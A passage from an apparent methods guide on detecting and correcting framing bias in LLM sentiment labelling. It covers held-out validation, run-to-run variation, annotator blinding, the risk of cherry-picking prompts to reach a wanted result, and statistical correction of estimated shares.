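*DeFrame* has the model correct itself. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls per question. The tests used social-bias benchmarks and eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The measure of success was the gap between the bias under positive and negative framings:

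$$\text{FD} = \text{Bias}(\text{positive framings}) - \text{Bias}(\text{negative framings})$$

The method reduced the average size of this gap by 92% and the bias by 93% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Other debiasing prompts often reduced the bias but left much of the gap, especially on a benchmark of harmful requests.

Revision alone sometimes removed most of the gap, without the opposite wording. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on questions about disability fell from 12.3 points without any correction to 2.1 when the model only revised its answer, and to 0.2 with all the steps. On questions about gender, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.1 points, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

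The BBQ results may not carry over to sentiment, because the correct answer to these BBQ questions is always "Unknown", so a method that makes a model more cautious will reduce both the bias and the gap. In sentiment scoring, the cautious answer is "neutral". A model that defaulted to it would also give similar answers under both framings, but it would miss real praise and complaints.

DeFrame also shows the model its own first answer before the revision, which could anchor the revised answer. Asking both questions in separate contexts and averaging the answers avoids this and takes half as many calls. DeFrame's advantage over averaging is that the model can detect when the two wordings conflict and reread the text. Whether that makes sentiment scores more accurate is untested, and a trial would need a count of how many positive and negative texts became neutral.

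## Detecting a shift with held-out checks

Calibration, averaging and blinding can each leave some bias behind, and calibration can also overcorrect. To measure any bias that remains, a researcher has to run the prompt on texts that people have already labelled and compare the scores with the labels. The prompt has to be final before the researcher sees those labels, because someone who has seen them can keep adjusting the prompt until it looks unbiased.

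1. Define the score in writing, including how to treat neutral and mixed texts.
2. Collect gold labels for a random sample of the texts, and split the sample into a development set and a held-out set.
3. Write and revise the prompts using the development set only.
4. Run the final paired prompts on both sets, several times each. Open the held-out set only now, and only once.
5. Compare the directional shift with the differences between runs of the same prompt.
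6. Report class-conditional errors, which are the error rates for truly positive and truly negative texts taken separately.

### Preparing the texts

The definition of sentiment comes first because it determines what the gold labels mean. In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) built a benchmark from Nepali tweets and told annotators to judge the sentiment the writer expresses, not the event. It also helps to write down how large a shift would matter. A one-point shift is harmless to someone looking for a 20-point difference between two products, but not to someone tracking monthly changes of two points.

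Petter Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, rules out using validation texts to improve a prompt, because the reported performance may then be too high. Luck alone can inflate it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 texts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on those texts, but about 90% on new ones. If a researcher rewrites a prompt because of a disappointing held-out result and tests it on the same texts, those texts have become development texts, and the researcher needs new ones for validation.

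Running the prompts on both the development and held-out sets shows how much their wording has been fitted to the development set. If the neutral prompt is right on 96% of the development texts and 90% of the held-out texts, its wording probably fits quirks of the development set. The shift also needs to be measured on both sets. If a framing raises the positive share by 11 points in one set and 2 points in the other, it may affect only some kinds of text, or the sets may be too small to measure the shift reliably.

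Texts used as examples in the prompt should not reappear in the test, because the model can copy their labels from the prompt. Copying inflates accuracy. It also hides framing bias, because the model will probably give the copied label however the prompt is framed. Near-copies cause the same problem. Baral and colleagues therefore removed 50 exact duplicates and kept all the sentences from each tweet in the same part of their data. For product reviews, a researcher might keep each reviewer's texts together.

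The model's training data may include a public benchmark and its labels, so texts from after the knowledge cutoff are safer, as they were in the stock-return experiments.

The number of texts needed depends on how precise the error rates have to be. Törnberg gives a practical minimum of 20 to 30 per label. If a prompt mislabels 26% of negative reviews, the 95% interval is about 9% to 43% with 25 negative reviews in the held-out set, and about 20% to 32% with 200. Estimating the directional shift doesn't require gold labels, so a researcher can use thousands of unlabelled texts.

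### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hotel chain has a held-out set of 200 positive and 200 negative reviews. Its neutral prompt asks only for a label. The framed prompt adds that the chain expects guests to be pleased with its renovated rooms.

| | Neutral prompt | Framed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews labelled negative | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | 20 of 200 (10%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
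| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Share labelled positive | 50% | 61% |

The added sentence lowers accuracy by 5 points but raises the positive share by 11. Among 400 reviews, it removes 12 errors on positive reviews and adds 32 on negative ones. These changes partly cancel in the accuracy figure, leaving 20 more errors, but all 44 raise the positive share.

To see how far chance could explain the shift, let $b$ be the number of labels that change from negative to positive, $c$ the number that change from positive to negative, and $n$ the number of texts. Then

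$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 44 labels move upward and no others change, then $b = 44$ and $c = 0$. The standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval for the shift is about 8 to 14 points.

The table doesn't show whether all the changes went upward. The framed prompt might have corrected all 20 of the neutral prompt's errors on negative reviews and made 52 new ones. The table allows at most 100 changes, 72 upward and 28 downward. In that case the shift would still be 11 points, but the interval would widen to about 6 to 16. A researcher should therefore keep the label of every text under both prompts, not just the totals.

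The standard significance test for paired labels is McNemar's test, which leaves out the texts that kept their label and checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. It divides $(b-c)^2$ by $b+c$, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result here is 44 if every change went upward and 19 in the most mixed case. Comparing the two positive shares as if they came from different sets of reviews would give an interval of about 4 to 18 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the reviews that are hard for one prompt are mostly hard for the other.

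#### A different mix of reviews

Half the reviews in the held-out set are positive, but the share may be different in the chain's full collection. If 80% of the full collection were positive and each prompt's error rates stayed the same, the neutral prompt would label 74% of the reviews positive and the framed prompt 82%. The framed prompt would also be slightly more accurate, at 91.6% against 90%.

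The framed prompt is better for estimating the positive share of this collection but worse for finding complaints, since it misses 26% of them instead of 10%. This weakness shows up in the class-conditional errors but not in accuracy or the positive share. The researcher can also use the class-conditional errors to predict results for a different mix of texts, as long as the texts of each kind are about as hard to label as those in the test.

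Törnberg also recommends reading the errors. With paired prompts, the most useful texts to read are those whose label changed. If most of them are lukewarm, the framing has moved the line between positive and negative. If most are sarcastic, the problem may be how the model handles sarcasm, with the framing only making it worse. Baral and colleagues describe an error that neutral wording might not prevent. A tweet wished Nepal's prime minister a happy Children's Day after blaming him for the deaths of girls who never got justice. Both annotators labeled it negative, but one of the smaller models labeled it positive in all three training runs, apparently because of the greeting.

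### When errors cancel

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Varun Kotte (2026) compared the labels of three open models with gold labels for tweets. Each model has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and labelled six sets of tweets under four prompts. The first, neutral prompt contained only the task. The second stressed safety, fairness and avoiding harm, the third described the model as a text-classification function, and the fourth asked for brief reasoning before the label. The table shows results for the neutral prompt, with sentiment in the last column and hate speech in the others.

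| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Estimated hateful share (true share 43.0%) | Macro F1, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 0.599 |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 0.670 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 0.702 |

Zephyr's estimate of the hateful share was exactly right, yet it mislabelled more than a quarter of the tweets. The set had 500 tweets, so the percentages imply that it missed about 68 hateful ones and flagged about 68 others. If $\pi$ is the true share, $m$ the rate of misses and $f$ the rate of false flags, the error in the estimated share is

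$$(1-\pi)f - \pi m$$

For Zephyr, this is $0.57 \times 0.239 - 0.43 \times 0.316$, or almost zero. The cancellation depends on the true share of hateful tweets. With the same error rates on a collection in which 10% of tweets are hateful, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful. The cancellation also depends on the task. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the rest, so its errors did not come close to cancelling.

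The prompt whose estimated share is closest to the true share can be the worse one at classifying individual tweets. When prompted to reason before answering, Zephyr put the hateful share at 47.0%, four points too high. But it missed 20.2% of hateful tweets, down from 31.6%, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of non-hateful tweets, also slightly fewer than before. The estimated share was less accurate than without reasoning because the misses and false flags no longer cancelled out.

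The same thing can happen with sentiment, where a model may mistake some complaints for praise and an equal number of favourable reviews for complaints. It is unknown whether this happened in Kotte's test, because Kotte reports only macro F1 for the 500 tweets in the sentiment task. A model that labels too many neutral tweets positive can have the same macro F1 as one that labels too many of them negative. The scores show that performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another. Zephyr had the highest macro F1 of the three models on hate speech and the lowest on sentiment.

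With three sentiment labels, a nine-cell table of the true labels against the model's labels shows whether the model mislabels negative texts as neutral or positive, which two error rates can't show. If the labels count as −1, 0 and +1, mislabeling a negative text as positive changes the average score twice as much as mislabeling it as neutral.

Kotte recommends checking 50 to 100 labelled texts, with every label represented, before scoring a whole collection. A sample this size would reveal errors as large as Mistral's but give only a rough estimate of a shift of a few points, so it is better for rejecting a bad prompt than for approving a good one.

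### How much do identical runs differ?

Some labels change between two prompts for reasons unrelated to wording. Besides sampling and rounding, *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists unannounced model updates and expert routing as causes. In models with expert routing, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can differ between runs. A temperature of zero doesn't prevent updates or routing differences, and some models don't offer the setting. Coqueret and colleagues illustrate the problem with sentiment labels for corporate filings and conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements.

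The remaining variation can be large. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings that should have produced identical answers. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning, so one-word labels should vary less.

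The directional shift should be compared with the differences in positive share among identical runs. Suppose the hotel chain runs each prompt five times. The neutral prompt gives positive shares between 49.5% and 50.5%, and the framed prompt gives shares between 60.5% and 61.5%. The 11-point shift is far larger than the 1-point spread among runs of the same prompt. If the framing had no effect, all five framed runs would come out above all five neutral runs only once in 252 tries. If the neutral prompt's share had ranged from 44% to 56%, and the framed prompt's share had varied as widely, a single run of each could have shown almost no shift or one twice as large.

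A silent update can make a model's scores more positive or more negative overall, unlike random variation between runs. A researcher who runs the neutral prompt on Monday and the framed prompt on Friday could mistake an update for a framing effect. Alternating the two prompts text by text exposes both to the same updates.

Repeating the runs doesn't make up for having few texts. The interval of 8 to 14 points reflects which reviews were chosen, so a thousand runs would barely narrow it.

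#### Combining the runs

Researchers often merge several runs into one label per text. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) repeated finance tasks, including sentiment analysis, 50 times and found that combining three to five runs made the results much more consistent. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) ran every combination of model and prompt three times on 428 software issue reports and used the label that at least two runs agreed on. It also reported the average and spread across the runs, which a majority vote would hide.

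Averaging over runs is better than voting for measuring framing bias. Suppose a framing raises the chance that a lukewarm review gets a positive label from 40% to 60%. Averaging the runs shows a shift of 20 points. With a majority vote over three runs, the chances become 35.2% and 64.8%, a shift of almost 30 points. Voting pushes each text's probability toward 0 or 1, much as a temperature of zero does. If the study will use voted labels, the researcher should measure the shift on voted labels too.

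Unstable labels are also an unreliable guide to which texts are ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open models label 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times, at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B changed their labels most often, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models changed theirs much less. For three of the seven models, the rate of label changes differed significantly between texts that divided human coders and texts that didn't, but for the other four the difference was close to zero. A researcher who used one of those four and had a human check only the texts with unstable labels would miss many of the ambiguous ones.

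### Prompts that agree with each other

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a check that a researcher can run before collecting any gold labels. Their Prompt Stability Score borrows from the study of human coders, which distinguishes whether one coder gives the same answers twice from whether different coders agree. There are two versions of the score:

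- **Within a prompt**, the model labels the same texts 30 times with the same prompt, and each run counts as a coder.
- **Between prompts**, a separate model, PEGASUS, paraphrases the original prompt, and each paraphrase counts as a coder. Raising PEGASUS's temperature produces paraphrases that stray further from the original.

Both versions measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

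$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Barrie and colleagues recompute the score after each new run to see when it settles, and resample the labels to get an interval. They apply this to six datasets with two tasks each, using up to 500 texts per task. In one dataset, the model labels the tone of New York Times articles as positive, negative or neutral, first for articles of all lengths and then for short ones only. The comparison tests whether results are less stable for long articles, which have more material to compress into one label.

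A low score can mean that the prompt is ambiguous, the texts are messy, the concept is poorly defined or the model is too weak, and the researcher can look into these problems before paying for human labels. A high score is harder to interpret, and Barrie and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee correct labels.

The hotel example shows that alpha reveals little about the direction of a shift. If the only changes are the 44 upward ones, the neutral and framed prompts disagree on 11% of the reviews. Chance disagreement would be about 49%, so alpha is 0.78. This is well above 0.667, the usual threshold for drawing tentative conclusions, even though the positive share differs by 11 points. If 22 labels had moved up and 22 down, alpha would still be 0.78, but the shift would be zero. Like FrameSens, alpha measures instability, so a researcher also needs something like BiasShift to measure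 direction.

Paraphrases also tend to keep whatever causes the bias, such as an instruction to look for complaints. Their scores can therefore agree closely and still be biased in the same direction, as can the scores from prompts combined in a vote. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) makes the same point about repeated runs, which can be perfectly stable and still systematically biased.

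Kotte's results on opinions about abortion show how large an error different prompts can share. People had judged 67.5% of the 280 tweets to be against abortion. Zephyr's estimates under the four prompts were 27.9%, 25.0%, 28.2% and 29.6%. The prompts were not paraphrases of one another, yet their estimates fell within 5 points of each other, which would have reassured someone comparing only those estimates. All four were about 40 points below the share people had found.

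Agreement between models has the same weakness. Rashid, White and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS label the sentiment of 400 Reddit posts. The two models agreed on 92.3% of them, but on a separate set of 150 posts with expert labels, their weighted F1 scores were only 0.662 and 0.645.

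Reversing the label order or scoring content-free inputs can expose some shared biases without gold labels. Comparing scores with gold labels can reveal others, if the gold labels are reliable.

### When people disagree about sentiment

Two studies from late 2026 show how much people can differ when they label the same texts independently. In the first, Baral and colleagues had two annotators label 5,614 Nepali sentences on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a separate "don't know" option. The sentences came from the tweets of nine politicians and two journalists. When "don't know" answers were excluded, the annotators chose the same point for 49.5% of the sentences. Agreement rose to 65.5% after each strong label was merged with its ordinary counterpart.

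The two annotators gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to only 2.4% of the sentences. They disagreed mostly about "neutral", which the first used for 29.5% of the sentences and the second for 45.0%. Of the 1,934 sentences that the first annotator called positive, the second called 906 neutral.

This kind of difference matters more for measuring bias than the low overall agreement does. If a model labelled 37% of these sentences neutral, it would overuse the label by the first annotator's standard and underuse it by the second's. A single annotator would have given a clear answer, but it would have depended on which annotator was hired. Measuring the shift between two prompts avoids this problem because it compares the model's labels under one prompt with its labels under the other. Annotator disagreement still makes it harder to decide which prompt is closer to the truth,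 and a written rule for lukewarm texts should reduce that disagreement.

Rashid and colleagues studied Reddit posts about weight gain in pregnancy. In a single post, a writer may be happy about the baby, upset about their body and asking a factual question. Two experts agreed on the label for 124 of 210 posts (59.0%). Cohen's kappa, another measure that subtracts chance agreement, was 0.344. A third expert settled all but ten of the disagreements. Those ten posts got three different labels, so Rashid and colleagues left them out of the test.

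Gemini 3 Flash made 52 errors on the 150 test posts, 29 of them on posts where the first two experts had disagreed. These disputed posts made up 38% of the 200 posts with a settled label. If the proportion was similar in the test set, the model was wrong on roughly half of the disputed posts and a quarter of the others. In some of the 29 errors, the model probably chose the same label as one of the experts. The other 23 errors are less defensible because the first two experts had agreed on those posts.

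Results on a further set of 106 posts show why each label should be checked separately. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS each identified 56 of the 58 posts that the experts had labelled negative. But their weighted F1 scores were 0.633 and 0.680, so most of their errors must have been on posts that the experts had labelled neutral or positive. This pattern would be consistent with a bias toward negative labels.

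#### What to do with disputed texts

Baral and colleagues kept only the sentences on which annotators agreed, which left 3,189. On the test portion of these, Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.896 for the three main labels. When it labelled them on the five-point scale, it gave the opposite polarity to the annotators' only 0.4% of the time. These are among the few results for a current leading model on sentiment, and they suggest that outright reversals are now rare, at least on clear texts.

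Baral and colleagues point out that the selection makes the test easier and leaves the boundary between neutral and positive poorly tested. This gap is serious for framing bias, because a slight push is most likely to change the labels of borderline texts.

A better approach is to keep the disputed texts and report them separately. The researcher can give class-conditional errors for the agreed texts and the directional shift for the disputed texts, since no single label is clearly right for them. The researcher can also accept more than one answer. When their annotators differed only on intensity, such as positive versus strongly positive, Baral and colleagues counted either label as correct.

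Some tasks may be too ambiguous for any comparison with human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. The test allows the model a larger margin when the humans disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass if the humans hardly agree at all. In simulations, this happened only when the agreement score was below about 0.1, and the paper advises against using the test when the score is below 0.2. The scores in both sentiment studies are above that level, so their gold labels are informative despite the disagreement.

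### Keeping the annotators blind

Annotators have to work without seeing the model's answers, because people tend to leave plausible labels unchanged. This rules out the cheapest way to get gold labels, which is to have someone check and correct a model's labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators identified the themes of quotes from recorded community conversations in New York and Boston, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions didn't save time, but annotators adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the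 reference, the models' measured performance also rose significantly.

Seeing a model's suggestions can sway even experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Experts labelled each interview both with and without seeing GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's topics were 44.0% correct when measured against the labels of experts who worked alone, and 71.4% correct when measured against the labels of experts who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases.

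Part of this increase could be genuine, since a suggestion can draw an expert's attention to a topic they had overlooked. The experiment covered only four interviews and had no third set of labels to check this. But even if the suggestions made the experts more accurate, their labels were no longer independent of the model, and a test of the model needs independent labels. Neither study involved sentiment, but more than one answer also seems reasonable for lukewarm reviews, which is what makes suggestions persuasive.

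Labels made this way can hide a framing bias or even reverse the comparison between two prompts. With the 400 hotel reviews, suppose the annotators start from the framed prompt's labels and correct only 30 of its 60 errors. The other 30 become gold labels, so the framed prompt appears to be right on 92.5% of the reviews instead of 85%. If the accepted errors are spread evenly, the neutral prompt appears to be right on 89.5%, which makes the more biased prompt look better. Annotators approved every label, and the final table would not reveal the problem.

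Annotators also need to be blind to the hypothesis. An annotator who knows that the study expects more complaints after a price rise may read "it was fine for the money" as a complaint if the review is from after the rise. Party names affected human coders as well as models in the Austrian manifestos, so annotators should not see names or dates unless the definition of the score requires them. Shuffling the reviews from before and after the price rise together helps to hide the comparison.

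Baral and colleagues used a setup that is easy to copy. Each annotator had a personal login to an app that showed only their own labels, not those of other annotators or the models. The models received the same written instructions as the annotators, so both did the same task.

This conflicts with Törnberg's otherwise good advice to compare the model's labels with the annotators', ask the model to explain its answers where they differ, and revise the instructions for the model or the annotators, since the model's reading is sometimes better. That is a sensible way to develop a definition, but it must use only the development set. Ideally, the annotators who label the held-out set should not have taken part in those discussions, because they may have learned the model's way of reading lukewarm texts. If two annotators disagree about a held-out text, the person who settles it should see the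 text and the written definition, but not the model's label.

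## From shifted scores to wrong conclusions

Researchers usually compare sentiment scores between products, parties or months, or relate them to something else, such as share prices. A prompt that shifts the scores can spoil these comparisons if it shifts some texts more than others.

Suppose a hotel chain uses a model to score reviews of two hotels from 0 to 100. The table shows how different shifts would change the average scores.

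| | City hotel | Airport hotel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Prompt lowers every score by 5 | 65 | 59 | 6 |
| Prompt lowers only the city hotel's scores, by 6 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Prompt lowers only the airport hotel's scores, by 6 | 70 | 58 | 12 |

A uniform shift makes both averages wrong but leaves the difference between them unchanged. It matters only if the chain compares an average with something outside the set, such as a target of 68 or last year's scores from another prompt. A shift that affects only one hotel can hide a difference, double it, or create one between two hotels that guests like equally.

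Many of the influences in earlier sections affect groups differently. Each party's name moved the scores of its manifesto statements in its own direction, and stating the purpose of the scores moved companies' scores toward their later returns. An unannounced model update halfway through a project likewise affects scores differently by date. Even a prompt that mentions no group can shift groups' scores unequally, because framing moves uncertain texts most and some groups write more lukewarm reviews than others. A score of 98 out of 100 can't rise by 5, so a prompt that pushes scores up will also narrow the gap between a good hotel and an excellent one.

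### Cut-offs make equal shifts unequal

Even a uniform shift in scores can distort a comparison when the scores are turned into labels. Suppose each hotel has 100 reviews, and the model labels a review positive if its probability of being positive is at least 0.5. A framed prompt adds 0.10 to every probability.

| Probability under the neutral prompt | City hotel | Airport hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 reviews | 50 reviews |
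| 0.45 | 40 reviews | 10 reviews |
| 0.10 | 10 reviews | 40 reviews |

Under the neutral prompt, both hotels have 50% positive reviews. Under the framed prompt, the reviews at 0.45 move to 0.55 and become positive, so the city hotel has 90% positive reviews and the airport hotel has 60%. The framing created a 30-point gap in the labels, while the difference between the hotels' average probabilities stayed at 10.5 points. This is another reason to keep the probabilities where a provider makes them available.

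### High accuracy is no protection

A few errors can badly distort a comparison if they all fall in one group. Suppose two groups of 1,000 reviews are each half positive, and a model mislabels 100 of the 2,000, for an accuracy of 95%. If all 100 are negative reviews from the first group that the model labels positive, the first group appears to be 60% positive and the second 50%. This difference would easily be statistically significant. Camuffo and colleagues cite a general proof by Ludwig and colleagues that estimates can be badly biased, however small the average error, if a model's errors are correlated with the variables under study.

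Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this kind in real data. They studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 of those codes, such as whether a parent expressed a religious aspiration. The models' errors depended on who was speaking, so some estimated effects differed greatly from those based on the sociologists' codes. These models are old, the task was subtler than sentiment scoring, and the interviews were machine translations. But the prompts followed good practice, with detailed definitions, four worked examples and written reasoning.

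### How often do model labels lead to a wrong conclusion?

Baumann and colleagues measured this problem on a large scale and call it LLM hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of varying an analysis until the result is significant. LLM hacking occurs when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance, ideology, hate speech and the tone of political advertisements. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

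They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with every set of model labels, running 1.4 million regressions in total. They treated the human result as the truth. A false positive is a significant difference that appears with the model labels but not with the human labels, a missed effect is one that appears only with the human labels, and a reversed effect is a significant difference in the wrong direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference.

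| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any model, because random errors affect both groups alike. The models' higher rates suggest that many of their errors depended on the group. As further evidence, several models did worse on some tasks than human labels did after Baumann and colleagues randomly flipped enough of them to match the model's F1 score. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to a wrong conclusion half the time.

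Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average and was within 10% of the human figure in only 2.7% of cases.

Judging the tone of political advertisements is the task closest to sentiment scoring. The risk for this task ranged from 18% to 31%, with GPT-4o at 25%. Larger models were no safer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the lowest risk. However, the groups compared were defined by keywords, text length and random splits, which is less like a real research question than comparing parties would be.

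The 31% figure measures how often the verdict on significance would change, and many of these changes involve results close to the threshold. If a difference falls just short of significance with human labels and just reaches it with GPT-4o's, it counts as a false positive, although the two estimates may be almost equal. Only 45% of GPT-4o's false positives involved an estimate that differed significantly from the human one. False positives were most common where the human result was itself borderline, approaching 70% for $p$-values close to 0.05. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's leading models probably do better, though going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk by only 5 points.

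### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted result

The risk is much greater if a researcher can try several combinations of model and prompt and report only one. Baumann and colleagues counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination gave a particular wrong answer.

| Wrong answer | Any of the 18 models | Seven best models only |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Hidden effect | 98.1% | 68.1% |
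| Reversed effect | about 68% | 19.9% |

Someone who wanted a significant difference could have found one among the tested combinations for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference. Limiting the choice to good models reduces the risk of wrong conclusions, especially reversals, but a false positive can still be found in seven cases out of ten. The search is also cheap. Labelling every text with all the prompts, and asking for confidence scores, cost about $520 in fees for the two OpenAI models. Hiring new human annotators until one team produces the desired result would cost far more and be hard to hide.

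These percentages come from choosing among models as well as prompts, so they overstate the effect of rewording alone. Kotte gives an example with a single model, Mistral, which labelled 37.1% of tweets about abortion as opposing it under a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% under one that asked for reasoning first. A researcher could defend either prompt, and both estimates were well below the 67.5% that people labelled as opposing it.

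Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance in whether a conclusion is wrong. False positives can still be easy to find, because this figure covers only whether a prompt contains examples and whether it is detailed or brief, not its exact wording. The regression also holds the F1 score constant, which hides any effect that a prompt has through accuracy, and the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. Finally, the figure is a share of the variance that the regression explains, which is only 15.4% of the total.

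The choice of prompt can also have no effect on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose five prompts give differences between two groups of −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 points. The differences average zero, and the kind of prompt does not predict the risk of error. A researcher who reports only the last result could still claim a 4-point difference.

The study also did not test leading prompts, meaning prompts written to push the labels one way. Some of its 199 prompts came from earlier research or annotation guidelines, and 72 were paraphrases by OpenAI's o3 model, which was instructed to keep the task exactly the same. The result of under 1% is therefore not evidence that a stated expectation, a party name or an earlier score is harmless. Such cues would shift the labels in a predictable direction, in addition to the scatter that Baumann and colleagues measured.

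### Correcting a share with known error rates

Gold labels can undo much of this damage. The simplest case is the share of positive texts in a collection. Positive labels come from two sources, truly positive texts that the model labels correctly and negative ones that it gets wrong:

$$\text{observed share} = \text{true share} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times \text{FPR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the proportion of truly positive texts that the model labels positive. FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of truly negative texts that it labels positive. Solving for the true share gives

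$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. In the hotel chain's held-out test, the model labelled 61% of the reviews positive when given the framed prompt, with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 26%. The corrected share is (0.61 − 0.26) / (0.96 − 0.26), or 50%, which matches the true share.

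That result was guaranteed, because the error rates came from the same reviews. The formula is useful for the chain's full collection, where the framed prompt gave 82% positive and the neutral prompt 74%. Correcting each figure with its own prompt's error rates gives 80% for both.

When the error rates are the same in both groups, the formula gives an observed difference equal to the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the framed prompt, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. Equal error rates shrink a real difference but can't create one, which may partly explain why missed effects were more common than false positives in Baumann and colleagues' study.

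#### Where the correction breaks down

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any uncertainty, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. For a model with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. Even with the hotel chain's better rates, the corrected 80% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 84% if the chain estimated those rates from 200 reviews of each kind. With 25 of each, the interval widens to about 70% to 90%.

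With very few gold labels, the corrected share can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the gold labels included only three items that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. The correction also can't recover cases when the model reports none, because an observed share of zero gives a corrected share of zero or less, whatever the error rates are. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

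An interval for the corrected share should account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier of similar review comments by resampling both the papers under review and the estimated error rates 10,000 times. The correction also required assuming that error rates measured on 164 pairs of comments held for all 65,704 pairs.

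This assumption can lead to wrong conclusions when the shift depends on the group. Suppose a chain has two hotels, each with 50% positive reviews, and the model has a TPR of 96% for both. Its FPR is 40% for a renovated hotel, because the prompt mentions the renovation, and 12% for the other. The observed positive shares are 68% and 54%. If the chain corrects both with the average FPR of 26%, they become 60% and 40%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 20. Measuring the error rates separately for each hotel and correcting with those would have removed the gap.

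### Prediction-powered inference

A random sample of gold labels makes assumptions about error rates unnecessary. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the model's average error on the sample and subtract it from the model's average score on everything else. If the model scores $N$ unlabelled texts $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ texts $x_j$ with gold labels $y_j$, and $f$ is the model's score, the estimated mean is

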